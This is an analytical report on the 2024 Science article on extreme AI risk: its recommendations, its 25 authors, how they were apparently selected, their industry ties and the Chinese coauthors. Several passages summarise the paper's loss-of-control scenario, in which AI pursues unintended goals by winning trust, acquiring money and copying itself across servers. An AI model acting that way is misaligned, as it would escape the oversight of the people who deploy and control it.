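# Author selection and cross-national coauthorship in Science articles on extreme AI risk

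## What was the paper, and who were its 25 authors?

On 20 May 2024 the journal *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a four-page article in which 25 authors working in six countries told governments and companies how to prepare for very dangerous AI systems. Extreme AI risk here means the possibility of very large harm from advanced AI, ranging from misuse that kills many people to an irreversible loss of human control over the systems. Three of the authors had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and four worked at Chinese universities. The list also included the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman had died two months before publication.

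When a first version of the paper came out in October 2023, TIME observed that its recommendations closely matched the most popular ones in a survey of experts from that May, and that the coauthors were endorsing views already common among policy researchers who worried about extreme risks. If that is right, much of what the paper added was the coauthors' endorsement.

### A Policy Forum article

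The article ran in the Policy Forum, the section of *Science* for short articles that argue for a policy. Contributors draw on work that is already in print, so the 2024 paper reports no experiment and no new data. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes the journal, has told contributors that "Opinion is acceptable but other views should be acknowledged" (quoted in *Engaging policy in science writing*, a study of the section by Ruhl, Posner and Ricketts). Manusights' *Science Formatting Requirements*, a commercial guide for authors, gives a length of 2,000 to 3,000 words and a maximum of 15 references.

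Editors work on these articles and often send them to outside reviewers. Oxford's research repository lists the 2024 paper as peer reviewed. Reviewers of these articles can check whether the argument is sound and the citations are fair, but they have no new result to test.

Ruhl and colleagues read all 220 Policy Forum articles from 2011 to 2015 and checked whether the authors took a clear position, named who should act, and specified what those actors should do. Just under 27% of the articles met all three criteria. The 2024 paper would easily meet them, since its authors recommend actions for governments, companies and public funders.

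### What the authors argued

The paper describes AI as it stood in 2023 and early 2024. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the text, noted that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could not reliably count to ten. Four years later, AI systems could write software and produce photorealistic images on demand. They still had little autonomy, though developers had already connected GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to web browsers and to tools for designing chemistry experiments. Companies were racing to build "generalist" systems that would match or exceed people at most cognitive work. The 2023 text asked readers to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform humans in many critical domains within that decade or the next, but it did not predict a date.

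The authors argue that people could lose control of AI because companies are building systems that plan and pursue goals on their own, and nobody knows how to align such systems reliably with complex human values. A system may end up with goals its makers never wanted, or a malicious user may deliberately give it harmful ones. If it is capable enough, it could then pursue those goals by gaining people's trust, acquiring money, or copying itself across servers around the world as computer worms do, and people might no longer be able to stop it. The authors also describe how competition could lead to a loss of control, as companies, governments and militaries hand decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper, and those that keep paying humans to check its work fall behind. The worst outcome they warn of is human extinction. They also warn of large-scale crime and terrorism, customised mass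 manipulation, automated warfare and pervasive surveillance, and they reject the idea that attention to these dangers must come at the expense of harms already visible in 2023, such as discrimination by algorithms.

The authors' most concrete request is that major technology companies and public funders spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They call this comparable to spending on capabilities, which is a little generous, since a company that met the minimum exactly could still spend twice as much on making its systems more powerful. "Ethical use" could also include a lot of work that has little to do with extreme risk. Even so, the request was far from current practice. The University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety.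 That figure measures publications rather than budgets, but the gap is wide enough that the difference hardly matters. The authors wanted the money to go to problems such as overseeing systems that can produce false but compelling output, understanding how models work inside, and detecting hazardous abilities earlier.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" recommended that governments have expert institutions that can act fast, with far more funding than almost any plan then provided. It compared the US AI Safety Institute's budget of $10 million a year with the US Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. It called for replacing voluntary risk assessments with mandatory ones that have enforceable consequences. It also called for developers to present "safety cases", structured arguments backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe, so that the burden of proof falls on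 the company rather than the regulator. Engineers in other fields already use safety cases, and the paper cites guidance on them for air navigation and hospital infusion pumps.

Some of the rules would change automatically, tightening if AI reached certain capability milestones and relaxing if progress slowed. For exceptionally capable future systems, the authors said governments should be ready to license development, restrict the systems' autonomy in important social roles, require security that could withstand state-sponsored hackers, and halt development and deployment if worrying abilities appeared.

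That last demand had become firmer over time. In the first version they posted online, Bengio and colleagues called for governments to be ready to "pause development". In a revised preprint, they changed "pause" to "halt", included deployment, and added the restriction on autonomy. The change is smaller than it looks, because in both versions the measures last only until adequate protections are ready.

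### From preprint to *Science*

The authors released the first version on 24 October 2023 as a preprint, a paper made public before a journal publishes it. This was a week before the first international AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November (Mukherjee, 2023, *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter warning countries*). The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2023), a research centre at Berkeley, announced the preprint under its own title as a "consensus paper" and linked to a separate policy supplement. The abstract also uses the phrase "consensus paper", which means that the authors agreed with one another. They had not measured opinion in the rest of the field.

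Journalists disagreed about what the document was and how many people wrote it. IBTimes UK reported 23 experts and TIME reported 24. The preprint lists 24 names, so TIME was right, and the figure of 23 may come from a slip or an earlier draft. Mukherjee called the text a letter. TIME also called it an open letter at first, then published a correction saying it was a paper. The difference affects what the names mean, because people who sign an open letter endorse a text that someone else may have written, while coauthors present a paper as their own work.

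The preprint had 24 authors. The journal version added a 25th, Trevor Darrell, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, who is listed sixth, right after his Berkeley colleague Pieter Abbeel. There seems to be no public explanation of when or why he joined. The announcement of the *Science* version on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, still gives the preprint's list of 24, which omits him.

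*Science* put the article online on 20 May 2024, one day before the second summit opened in Seoul, and included it in the issue dated 24 May. The University of Oxford's press release explicitly linked the article to the summit, and in it coauthor Philip Torr said it was time to move from vague proposals to concrete commitments. Both versions came out just before a meeting of the governments they addressed. The press release shows that the authors wanted leaders at the summit to notice the second version. Their intention for the first can only be inferred from its date, though the inference is easy.

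Oxford's repository lists 9 September 2023 as the date *Science* accepted the article. This is almost certainly wrong, because the preprint appeared more than six weeks later and the article's reference list includes papers from April 2024.

### The three Turing Award winners

The list opens with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has given the award since 1966. ACM (2024) describes it as its most prestigious award, given for technical contributions of lasting and major importance to computing. Google funds the $1 million prize. The judges do not assess anyone's views on regulation.

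Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Hinton, of the University of Toronto, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, who is not an author of the paper. They received it for breakthroughs in deep neural networks, according to the University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton*. These networks are programs made of many layers of simple connected units, and they learn by adjusting the strength of the connections as they process examples. Nearly all the systems the paper is about are deep neural networks, so Bengio and Hinton were warning about a technology they had helped create.

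Yao won the 2000 Turing Award for work in a different field, the theory of computation, as Tsinghua University's *Princeton University's Andrew Chi Chih Yao Wins the ACM's 2000 A. M. Turing Award* (2001) records. His contributions included the theory of pseudorandom numbers (numbers that a fixed procedure generates but no practical test can tell from random ones), cryptography, and communication complexity, the study of how much information separate parties must exchange to solve a problem together. He was at Princeton when he won and at Tsinghua University in Beijing when he joined the paper.

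Kahneman was the only Nobel laureate among the authors on the day of publication, although the press release mentions laureates in the plural. Hinton also won the Nobel Prize in Physics, but not until October 2024.

### The full list

The table below lists Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues in the order they appear in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, with each author's first-listed institution. The organising authors, Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, come last, and an asterisk marks them as the paper's contacts.

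| Author | Main field | Institution | Country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yoshua Bengio | Deep learning | Mila / Université de Montréal | Canada |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Deep learning | University of Toronto | Canada |
| Andrew Yao | Theory of computation | Tsinghua University | China |
| Dawn Song | AI security and privacy | UC Berkeley | US |
| Pieter Abbeel | Reinforcement learning | UC Berkeley | US |
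| Trevor Darrell | Computer vision | UC Berkeley | US |
| Yuval Noah Harari | History | Hebrew University of Jerusalem | Israel |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Computer vision | Tsinghua University | China |
| Lan Xue | Public policy | Tsinghua University | China |
| Shai Shalev-Shwartz | Machine learning theory | Hebrew University of Jerusalem | Israel |
| Gillian Hadfield | Law and economics | University of Toronto | Canada |
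| Jeff Clune | Reinforcement learning | University of British Columbia | Canada |
| Tegan Maharaj | Machine learning | University of Toronto | Canada |
| Frank Hutter | Automated machine learning | University of Freiburg | Germany |
| Atılım Güneş Baydin | Machine learning | University of Oxford | UK |
| Sheila McIlraith | Artificial intelligence | University of Toronto | Canada |
| Qiqi Gao | Politics and law | East China University of Political Science and Law | China |
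| Ashwin Acharya | AI policy | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | US |
| David Krueger | AI safety | University of Cambridge | UK |
| Anca Dragan | Reinforcement learning | UC Berkeley | US |
| Philip Torr | Computer vision | University of Oxford | UK |
| Stuart Russell | Artificial intelligence | UC Berkeley | US |
| Daniel Kahneman | Psychology | Princeton University | US |
| Jan Brauner* | AI safety | University of Oxford | UK |
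| Sören Mindermann* | AI safety | University of Oxford | UK |

That makes seven authors in the United States, six in Canada, five in the United Kingdom, four in China, two in Israel and one in Germany. Mindermann also had a post at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, and counting him there would give Canada seven and the United Kingdom four. Every institution in the table is a university or a research institute, though some authors also held company posts. Bengio and colleagues disclose, for example, that Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye.

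The authors cluster more by university than by country. Five are at Berkeley, four each are at Toronto and Oxford, and three are at Tsinghua, so four universities account for 16 of the 25.

Six authors work mainly outside computer science. Harari is in the history department of the Hebrew University. Kahneman was a psychologist who won the Nobel Prize in economics, which is presumably why the press release calls him an economist. Xue's address is Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, and the references include two articles he cowrote for the journal *Chinese Public Administration*. The University of Oxford groups him with Gao and Hadfield as legal scholars and social scientists. Hadfield is closer to technical AI research than the other two, having written with computer scientists about how the theory of incomplete contracts applies to AI alignment. Acharya is the hardest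 to classify, because IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes him only as one of its researchers. He narrowly belongs with the six because the references include a report he cowrote that maps published research on AI safety, which is analysis of a technical field for policy purposes.

Nineteen of the 25 are technical researchers, a high share for this section of the journal. In the Policy Forum articles that Ruhl and colleagues rated most specific about policy, an average of 39% of authors came from law and policy institutions, which would be nine or ten people on a team of 25. The 2024 paper had four, or five (20%) counting Kahneman, whose Princeton address was its School of Public and International Affairs. The comparison is loose, because more than half of the older articles came from medicine, environment and agriculture.

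According to the press release, the authors come from "the US, China, EU, UK, and other AI powers". Hutter is the only one who gave an address in the EU. Nobody gave an address in France, which has a large AI research community, or in India, Japan, Russia, Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia, Australia or the Arab world. South Korea is also missing, although its government was about to host the summit that the authors hoped to influence. These addresses are places of work, and a count by nationality or birthplace would be more varied.

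## Why were these people chosen?

Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, who organised the paper, do not seem to have explained in any interview, talk or post how they chose their coauthors, and nobody has said who declined an invitation. The available evidence is a handful of remarks that authors made when the two versions came out, the press release, and the paper's references and disclosures. The remarks and the press release came after the authors had agreed to join, so they are better evidence of what the group wanted readers to notice than of how the organisers picked people.

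### A coauthor's three reasons

The most direct statement comes from JanB, in *All of JanB's Comments + Replies*, a page on LessWrong, a discussion site where users write a great deal about AI risk. JanB commented as a coauthor when the preprint by Bengio and colleagues came out in October 2023, and is almost certainly Brauner, the only Jan among the 24 authors. In the thread under the preprint, another user also pointed to JanB as one of the authors. Many of JanB's other comments answer technical questions about a paper on detecting when language models lie, which Brauner also cowrote.

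JanB gave three reasons for liking the paper and working on it. Top academic AI researchers from the West and China had written it together, "with no participation from industry". It was the first detailed explanation of societal-scale risks from AI by a group of highly credible experts. And it was the first joint expert statement on what governments and technology companies should do, apart from pausing AI.

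The second reason depends heavily on the words "highly credible experts", because detailed explanations of the risks already existed. In their revised preprint, Bengio and colleagues cite two from June 2023, one by Dan Hendrycks and two coauthors and the other by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who also coauthored the preprint.

The third reason is harder to defend, because the October preprint was new mostly in its combination of people. The preprint also cites *Frontier AI regulation*, in which Markus Anderljung, Gillian Hadfield and 22 others proposed rules for the most advanced AI systems in July 2023. Like the preprint, that paper had 24 expert authors making joint recommendations to governments. But they included people who worked for AI companies, such as Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and they did not include the preprint's three Turing Award winners or its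 group from Chinese universities.

The Chinese authors could also help answer the objection to regulation that China would get there first. One reader, replying to JanB, welcomed the collaboration because Westerners raised this objection so often. A professor from Tsinghua might do more to answer it than a fourth professor from Berkeley. Neither organiser has said that he had this in mind, but the two sides were already in contact. Several of the authors met that same month at a gathering of Chinese and Western AI scientists at Ditchley Park in England.

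### Russell on vested interests, Abbeel on tone

Russell made the point about industry more carefully in an email to TIME. He wrote that the authors wanted to present what they felt was clear thinking on AI safety, "reasonably free of influence from vested interests". Unlike "no participation from industry", that wording allows for some company ties.

Independence mattered because the authors were calling for regulation, and some developers and commentators were already warning that licences for the most capable systems would favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork. Bengio told TIME that this was a "completely false argument", since the burden would fall only on companies building the largest and most capable models. He worried instead that companies would get legislators to weaken the rules. Russell dismissed the idea that big AI companies were cynically seeking regulation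 to shut out small ones.

Both professors could make these replies more easily because they had no AI executive as a coauthor. If the head of a leading laboratory had cowritten a request for licences, the suspicion would have been hard to dispel, whether or not it was fair. This is probably the best reason for leaving such people out, although no author has stated it.

Pieter Abbeel is the only author who has publicly explained why he joined this effort after staying out of others. TIME reports that he had not signed the earlier open letters of 2023, and that he found the new text's cautiously optimistic tone closer to his own view than their more alarming one. The text by Bengio and colleagues offers reassurance, including talk of curing diseases and a closing line about a responsible path. It also warns that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction, the same danger named in the best-known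 letter of that spring. Abbeel seems to have wanted such a warning to come with a plan and some hope.

His name was more valuable to the organisers because he was a leading robotics researcher who had signed neither of that year's prominent statements. Bengio and Russell had signed both, and Hinton had signed the second, so by October another warning from any of them told readers little about whether concern was spreading. His support was better evidence that it was. There is no evidence that Brauner and Mindermann softened the text to attract people like him, though it did win him over.

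### How the press release described the authors

For the *Science* version, the University of Oxford gave journalists a list of "notable co-authors" with a short description of each. Its seven entries cite rather different kinds of authority.

According to the first entry, Hinton is the world's most-cited computer scientist and Dawn Song is the most-cited scholar in AI security and privacy. Citations show how much other researchers have used someone's work, but they are weak evidence of good judgement about regulation. The case for choosing Song is stronger because the paper covers hacking and the theft of AI systems.

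Andrew Yao is listed next, as China's first Turing Award winner. The description links a scientific honour to a country, though a little loosely, because he was at Princeton when he won the award.

The release then credits Russell with writing the standard textbook on artificial intelligence and Shai Shalev-Shwartz with writing the standard textbook on machine learning theory. People who teach the field trust those who write its textbooks, so the description is a useful answer to anyone who thinks only outsiders worry about extreme AI risk.

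Yuval Noah Harari's entry calls him one of the world's most influential public intellectuals, which is a claim about his audience. Daniel Kahneman's entry cites his Nobel Prize and calls him the most-cited economist, so his authority comes from his standing in another field. Neither entry mentions any knowledge of AI.

Lan Xue, Qiqi Gao and Hadfield are listed together as "department-leading AI legal scholars and social scientists". This description is oddly modest compared with the others, since most departments have a leading scholar. But these three have some of the most relevant expertise on the list, because about half of the paper is about what governments should do.

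The last entry groups well-known AI researchers by subfield. Abbeel, Jeff Clune and Anca Dragan represent reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards. Trevor Darrell, Philip Torr and Ya-Qin Zhang represent computer vision, and Frank Hutter represents automated machine learning, the use of software to design learning systems. Song appears here a second time. This entry is presumably meant to show that concern had spread across the field, since expertise in image recognition does not obviously help anyone decide when to halt AI development.

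The entry ends with "several researchers in AI safety", without naming them. These must include David Krueger, Brauner and Mindermann, who had worked on the paper's subject for years. The release gives its vaguest description to the authors with the most direct expertise, apart from Russell, whom it introduces through his textbook. Oxford's press officers may have thought, probably correctly, that journalists would care more about a Nobel laureate. The choice still suggests that they were promoting the authors' general standing more than their knowledge of extreme risk.

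The list in the release names 17 of the 25 authors, but the release never mentions Yoshua Bengio, the first author. This looks like an oversight, so it would be a mistake to treat the list as a careful ranking.

Descriptions of the authors emphasise their countries as much as their honours. In October 2023 the policy supplement to the preprint by Bengio and colleagues introduced them as leading scientists and governance experts from the US, China, the EU, the UK and other countries. The press release described them in nearly the same way seven months later. TIME's article on the preprint reviewed AI regulation in the same four jurisdictions. The organisers may well have wanted at least one author from each of the jurisdictions whose governments mattered most to them, which would help to explain why they included Hutter, the only author based in the EU.

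Having authors at many institutions also brought the article publicity. The Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024) celebrated the five authors from that Toronto research centre, and its president said that their recommendations would be up for discussion when he went to Seoul. Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024), a notice about Xue's part in the article, introduced a full Chinese translation. The notice's title uses the word *lianming*, which means signing something jointly and is common in reports of petitions and open letters. Its writer apparently saw coauthoring the article as much like signing an open letter.

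### Expertise and acquaintance

The references roughly indicate how many of the authors had already worked on the subject. In the revised preprint, Bengio and colleagues cite earlier work on AI risk or its regulation by nine of the 24 authors then listed: Bengio, Abbeel, Hadfield, Tegan Maharaj, Krueger, Dragan, Russell, Brauner and Mindermann. On governance, they cite Hadfield most often, for publications on international institutions, a national registry of large models, and markets for private regulators. Dragan, Abbeel and Russell had all worked on *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper about whether an AI system would let people turn it off.

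The count is crude because a short paper cannot cite everyone. Song's work on security, for example, is plainly relevant but is not cited. The *Science* version added references to work by Xue and Ashwin Acharya. Still, about fifteen of the original authors had no relevant publication in the paper's references, and most of them were probably chosen for their standing, field or country.

Personal connections probably mattered too, since a worldwide search for the most distinguished people would be unlikely to draw 16 of 25 authors from four universities. Brauner and Mindermann were colleagues of two other authors at Oxford, and Mindermann was a colleague of Bengio at Mila. According to Tsinghua University, all three Tsinghua authors had roles at its Institute for AI International Governance: Xue ran it, Yao chaired its academic committee, and Zhang sat on that committee. One willing member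 of each group could have recruited the others, which is a normal way to assemble a paper, but there is no record of it happening here.

In the first version, Bengio and colleagues used asterisks to mark only Brauner and Mindermann as equal contributors. The two were also the only authors whom Oxford offered for interviews. For its point about present and future harms, the text cites an article that Brauner wrote with Alan Chan for TIME in August 2023. The organisers probably wrote most of the draft and the others commented on it, though the asterisks do not prove that.

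When LessWrong readers asked about Kahneman's posthumous listing, JanB replied that Kahneman had approved the version that followed peer review, before the journal's editorial changes. In a discussion of the *Science* article by Bengio and colleagues, a team member recalled that the other authors were not asked to approve the final edits either. Coauthors therefore approved a nearly finished text. It is not known how much each of them had written, or whether that would satisfy the usual rules on authorship.

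### How independent of industry were they?

Seven of the 25 authors disclosed a current or recent tie to a company that works on AI or invests in it. The table separates frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models, from other firms. It draws on the disclosures by Bengio and colleagues and on TIME's description of Abbeel.

| Author | Company | Frontier developer? | Tie in October 2023? |
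| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pieter Abbeel | Covariant (robotics); AIX Ventures (investment) | No | Yes, at Covariant |
| Dawn Song | Oasis Labs (data privacy) | No | Very probably; no start date disclosed |
| Shai Shalev-Shwartz | Mobileye (driver assistance) | No | Very probably; no start date disclosed |
| Trevor Darrell | Prompt AI (computer vision) | No | Not yet an author |
| Jeff Clune | Google DeepMind | Yes | Unclear; no start date disclosed |
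| Anca Dragan | Google DeepMind | Yes | Probably not; joined after the manuscript was written |
| Gillian Hadfield | OpenAI (adviser, 2018–2023) | Yes | Unclear; ended during 2023 |

Taken literally, JanB's claim of "no participation from industry" was wrong at the time. Abbeel was president and chief scientist of Covariant, a company he had cofounded. The TIME article that JanB recommends for background in the same comment introduces Abbeel by his company posts before mentioning his professorship.

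A narrower claim is much better supported. Nobody wrote the preprint on behalf of a company, and if "industry" meant the few laboratories racing to build general-purpose AI, no author is known to have worked for one in October 2023. Clune may have had his tie to Google DeepMind by then, and Hadfield's work for OpenAI had either just ended or was about to end. Hinton had left Google in May after a decade there.

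By the time *Science* published the article, the narrower claim had weakened as well. Dragan had joined Google DeepMind and Clune had a tie to it, so two of the 25 were connected to a company whose conduct the authors wanted to change. Dragan joined after the authors had written the manuscript, so her move is not evidence about how she was chosen. But it affects how a reader in May 2024 should have interpreted the press release, which called all 25 "leading academic experts" and mentioned no company posts.

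The ties to other firms raise a different, smaller problem. Bengio and colleagues wanted the closest scrutiny to fall on a few systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and wanted regulators to spare small and predictable models from undue bureaucracy. A robotics start-up or a small computer vision company would face little of the burden. This could mean that these authors had nothing to lose and could speak freely. But they were also recommending strict rules for much larger companies and lighter ones for businesses more like their own, which might suit an investor in AI start-ups. There is no sign that such interests shaped the text, and the recommendation to focus on the largest systems was common among people with no company.

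Industry money can also reach academics indirectly. The Vector Institute, where Hinton, Clune, Hadfield, Sheila McIlraith and Maharaj all had positions, gets part of its funding from industry sponsors across several sectors of the Canadian economy, alongside the governments of Ontario and Canada. This is too remote to count as company participation. If it did count, hardly any prominent AI researcher would qualify as independent. Independent experts are already hard to find for a list like this one, because the people who understand the most advanced systems tend to have worked for the companies that build them or had offers from them.

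The fairest comparison is with the extinction statement of May 2023. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published a 22-word sentence saying that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It wanted to publicize the growing number of experts and public figures who took the danger seriously, so signatures from company leaders helped. As TIME notes, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed. The October preprint had no authors who represented a frontier developer. It made costly demands of large companies, including legal liability for harms they could have foreseen, whereas the May statement committed its signatories to nothing in particular.

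Russell's phrase, "reasonably free", is a fair description of a list like that. Hadfield, the one former OpenAI adviser on it, criticised the laboratories in Oxford's press release for "spending far less on safety than they spend on creating more capable AI systems", and called the paper's one-third share for safety and ethical use a minimum.

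## Who were the Chinese authors, and why might they have joined?

Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Lan Xue and Qiqi Gao each ran an institute at a Chinese university when the preprint came out in October 2023. Xue and Gao also sat on a government committee on AI. None of the four seems to have publicly explained why he joined the paper, so the best evidence of their reasons is what they said and did before and after joining.

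The Chinese authors were not representative of Chinese opinion. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements from both countries. They write that an influential minority of Chinese scholars worry that advanced AI could threaten human existence. The size of this minority is unclear because they searched only for people who acknowledged extreme risks.

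### Yao and Zhang

Yao comes from Shanghai. He moved to the United States in 1967 and returned to China in 2004 to join Tsinghua University, according to *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025). There he created the "Yao Class", a very selective programme whose graduates have founded some of China's leading AI start-ups. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) reports that he began raising AI safety in public talks around 2020 and did so more often and more urgently in 2023. His interest in the subject therefore predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022.

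Yao approaches the problem as a theorist. He told Jin in 2025 that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. Theorists can often prove that an algorithm will do what its designer wants, but nobody can do that for a large neural network. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, he said that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated" (quoted in Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

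Yao's access to government is harder to establish than his prestige. Sheehan, interviewed by Colville (2024) in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, called him one of the computer scientists whom Chinese officials listen to most. But Sheehan had not seen Yao's name among the speakers at study sessions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, and said Yao's influence at that level was a matter of inference.

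Zhang spent much of his career in industry, including as an executive at Microsoft and president of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, before he became dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. In May 2023 he said that countries should put safety and responsibility above technical and industrial advances, according to CGTN's *AI safety and responsibility above all else* (2023). Wasil and Durgin quote him comparing AI to nuclear technology that same year and suggesting that humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium and radium.

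Zhang was more cautious about money. In October 2023, in the preprint and one other joint text, he joined in asking AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. By late November he was asking for 10% of capital, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024). Yicai, a Chinese business news service, reports that he gave the same figure at a Beijing forum in March, probably in 2024. He may have seen 10% as a realistic first step, or he may have accepted a number in the joint texts that he would not have chosen himself. Either way, his coauthorship is weak evidence that he would press for every recommendation at home.

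### Xue and Gao

Xue studies public policy. He ran Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and was dean of Schwarzman College, whose master's programme draws about 80% of its students from abroad. Singer and colleagues describe him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

Xue had also worked on AI rules before most governments paid much attention to extreme risk. As Sheehan notes, he chaired the Ministry of Science and Technology expert committee that published six ethical norms for AI in September 2021. One was that AI should always remain under human control. The norms were guidance from a single ministry and had little force, but this principle is close to the central concern of the paper he joined two years later.

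Gao was dean of the political science institute at East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai and sat on the same ministry committee as Xue, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. A biography on the website of the Dutch bookseller Donner says that the committee had eight members and that Gao also directed a university institute on AI and big data. His earlier views on extreme risk are the hardest of the four to trace, and neither Sheehan nor Wasil and Durgin quote any warning from him.

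The four could answer different doubts about the paper. Yao's name makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as a fantasy of people who do not understand computers. Zhang had run a large technology company, so he knew what he was asking of companies when he called on them to move money into safety. Xue and Gao had helped a Chinese ministry write principles for AI and could judge which proposals officials in Beijing might take seriously.

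Professors were also a better choice for a Chinese audience than Americans might assume. Sheehan writes that technology executives often dominate AI policy debates in the United States, whereas in China academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies and business leaders are less able, or less eager, to shape public debate. The organisers therefore lost little influence in Beijing by leaving company heads off the list.

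### The meeting at Ditchley Park

In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The meeting was a Track II dialogue, in which people from different countries discuss policy without representing their governments, though the governments often know about the talks.

The participants issued a joint statement in English and Chinese, which Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI published in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They wrote that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. They asked governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level and independent audits of the companies building the most advanced ones. They also wanted clear red lines, with operators required to immediately shut down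 any AI system that crossed one, along with every copy of it. They called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

That last request is nearly the same as the one in the preprint, except that Bengio and colleagues also count spending on "ethical use" towards the third. The two texts came out within about a week of each other, and six of the statement's 19 signatories also co-wrote the preprint: the four conveners, Dawn Song and Gillian Hadfield. One group very probably got the one-third figure from the other, but it is impossible to tell which group had it first.

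The Ditchley signatories also wanted the registration rule to cover open-source copies of a model, which anyone can download. But in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping had announced on 18 October, the Chinese government called for making AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms. Registration would not forbid that, but it would make it harder. Yao and Zhang were evidently willing to sign something that went beyond their government's policy.

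### Does the network explain the list?

The meeting probably did not produce the paper. CHAI wrote on 31 October that the meeting had taken place "earlier this month", while Sheehan puts it shortly after the preprint, which would mean the last week of October. Bengio and colleagues were already looking up web pages for the preprint's references on 15 September. But an international meeting like this takes more than a few days to arrange, so the four conveners must have been in contact well before it, and either Bengio or Russell could have passed Yao and Zhang an invitation to join the paper.

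Neither Xue nor Gao signed the Ditchley statement, so they probably joined the paper in a different way from those who did. The table combines the list of signatories with information from Tsinghua and Concordia AI about the authors' positions.

| Author | Ditchley meeting | Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Science ministry's AI committee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andrew Yao | Convener | Chair of academic committee | None known |
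| Ya-Qin Zhang | Convener | Member of academic committee | None known |
| Lan Xue | Not a signatory | Head | Chair |
| Qiqi Gao | Not a signatory | None known | Member |

Yao and Zhang knew Bengio and Russell, Xue worked with Yao and Zhang at Tsinghua, and Gao served on Xue's committee. This chain of connections is the most likely explanation for Gao's involvement in particular, since he worked in another city and had no obvious link to the Western authors. However, nobody has described how he was invited.

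The same chain should also have led to Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who is not an author. He signed the Ditchley statement and the extinction statement of May 2023, and Singer and colleagues place him on what appears to be the same government committee as Xue and Gao. HongJiang Zhang, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, also signed at Ditchley and is not an author either. Zeng and Zhang may have declined, or Brauner and Mindermann may not have asked them. Acquaintance is therefore a fairly good explanation of how the organisers could have reached the four Chinese authors, but a much weaker one of why they ended up with these four.

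Several organisations could have acted as go-betweens. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, organised the Ditchley meeting with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). CHAI has the clearest connection to both projects because Russell founded it and it publicised the preprint.

A weaker link runs through Fynn Heide, the press contact for the meeting. He cowrote *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers of such events. It was published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where *Science* coauthor Ashwin Acharya worked. Few people were trying to connect Chinese and Western AI scientists in 2023, so links like this one are to be expected whether or not they had anything to do with the paper.

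Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, looks like a natural intermediary, but there is decent evidence that it had no formal role in the preprint. Its newsletter covers the preprint as outside news and mentions no part in it, although the same issue mentions that three Concordia AI staff had cowritten a survey of research on AI alignment. This does not rule out an informal introduction, which an intermediary might prefer to keep private. Concordia AI sent its chief executive to the Bletchley summit, and in December 2023 it chaired a session at a forum that Tsinghua helped to organise.

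### China in the two versions

The main text of the preprint does not name any country. Bengio and colleagues wrote about "national institutions" and "international race dynamics", and cited no Chinese law or policy document. In the *Science* version, they named China among the key players that had taken first steps on AI governance and cited its 2023 rules on generative AI. They also added citations to two articles that Xue had cowritten on "agile governance", an approach in which regulators adjust rules quickly as a technology changes.

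The citations of Xue's articles are the best sign of Chinese input. Few of the Western authors are likely to read the Chinese journal that published them, so Xue or someone who knew his work probably suggested them. But the idea they support was already in the preprint, where the authors wanted institutions that could act swiftly and avoid inflexible laws. Xue may have shaped that passage from the beginning and supplied the references later. The organisers may equally have looked for a suitable place to cite a coauthor, and both practices are common among academics.

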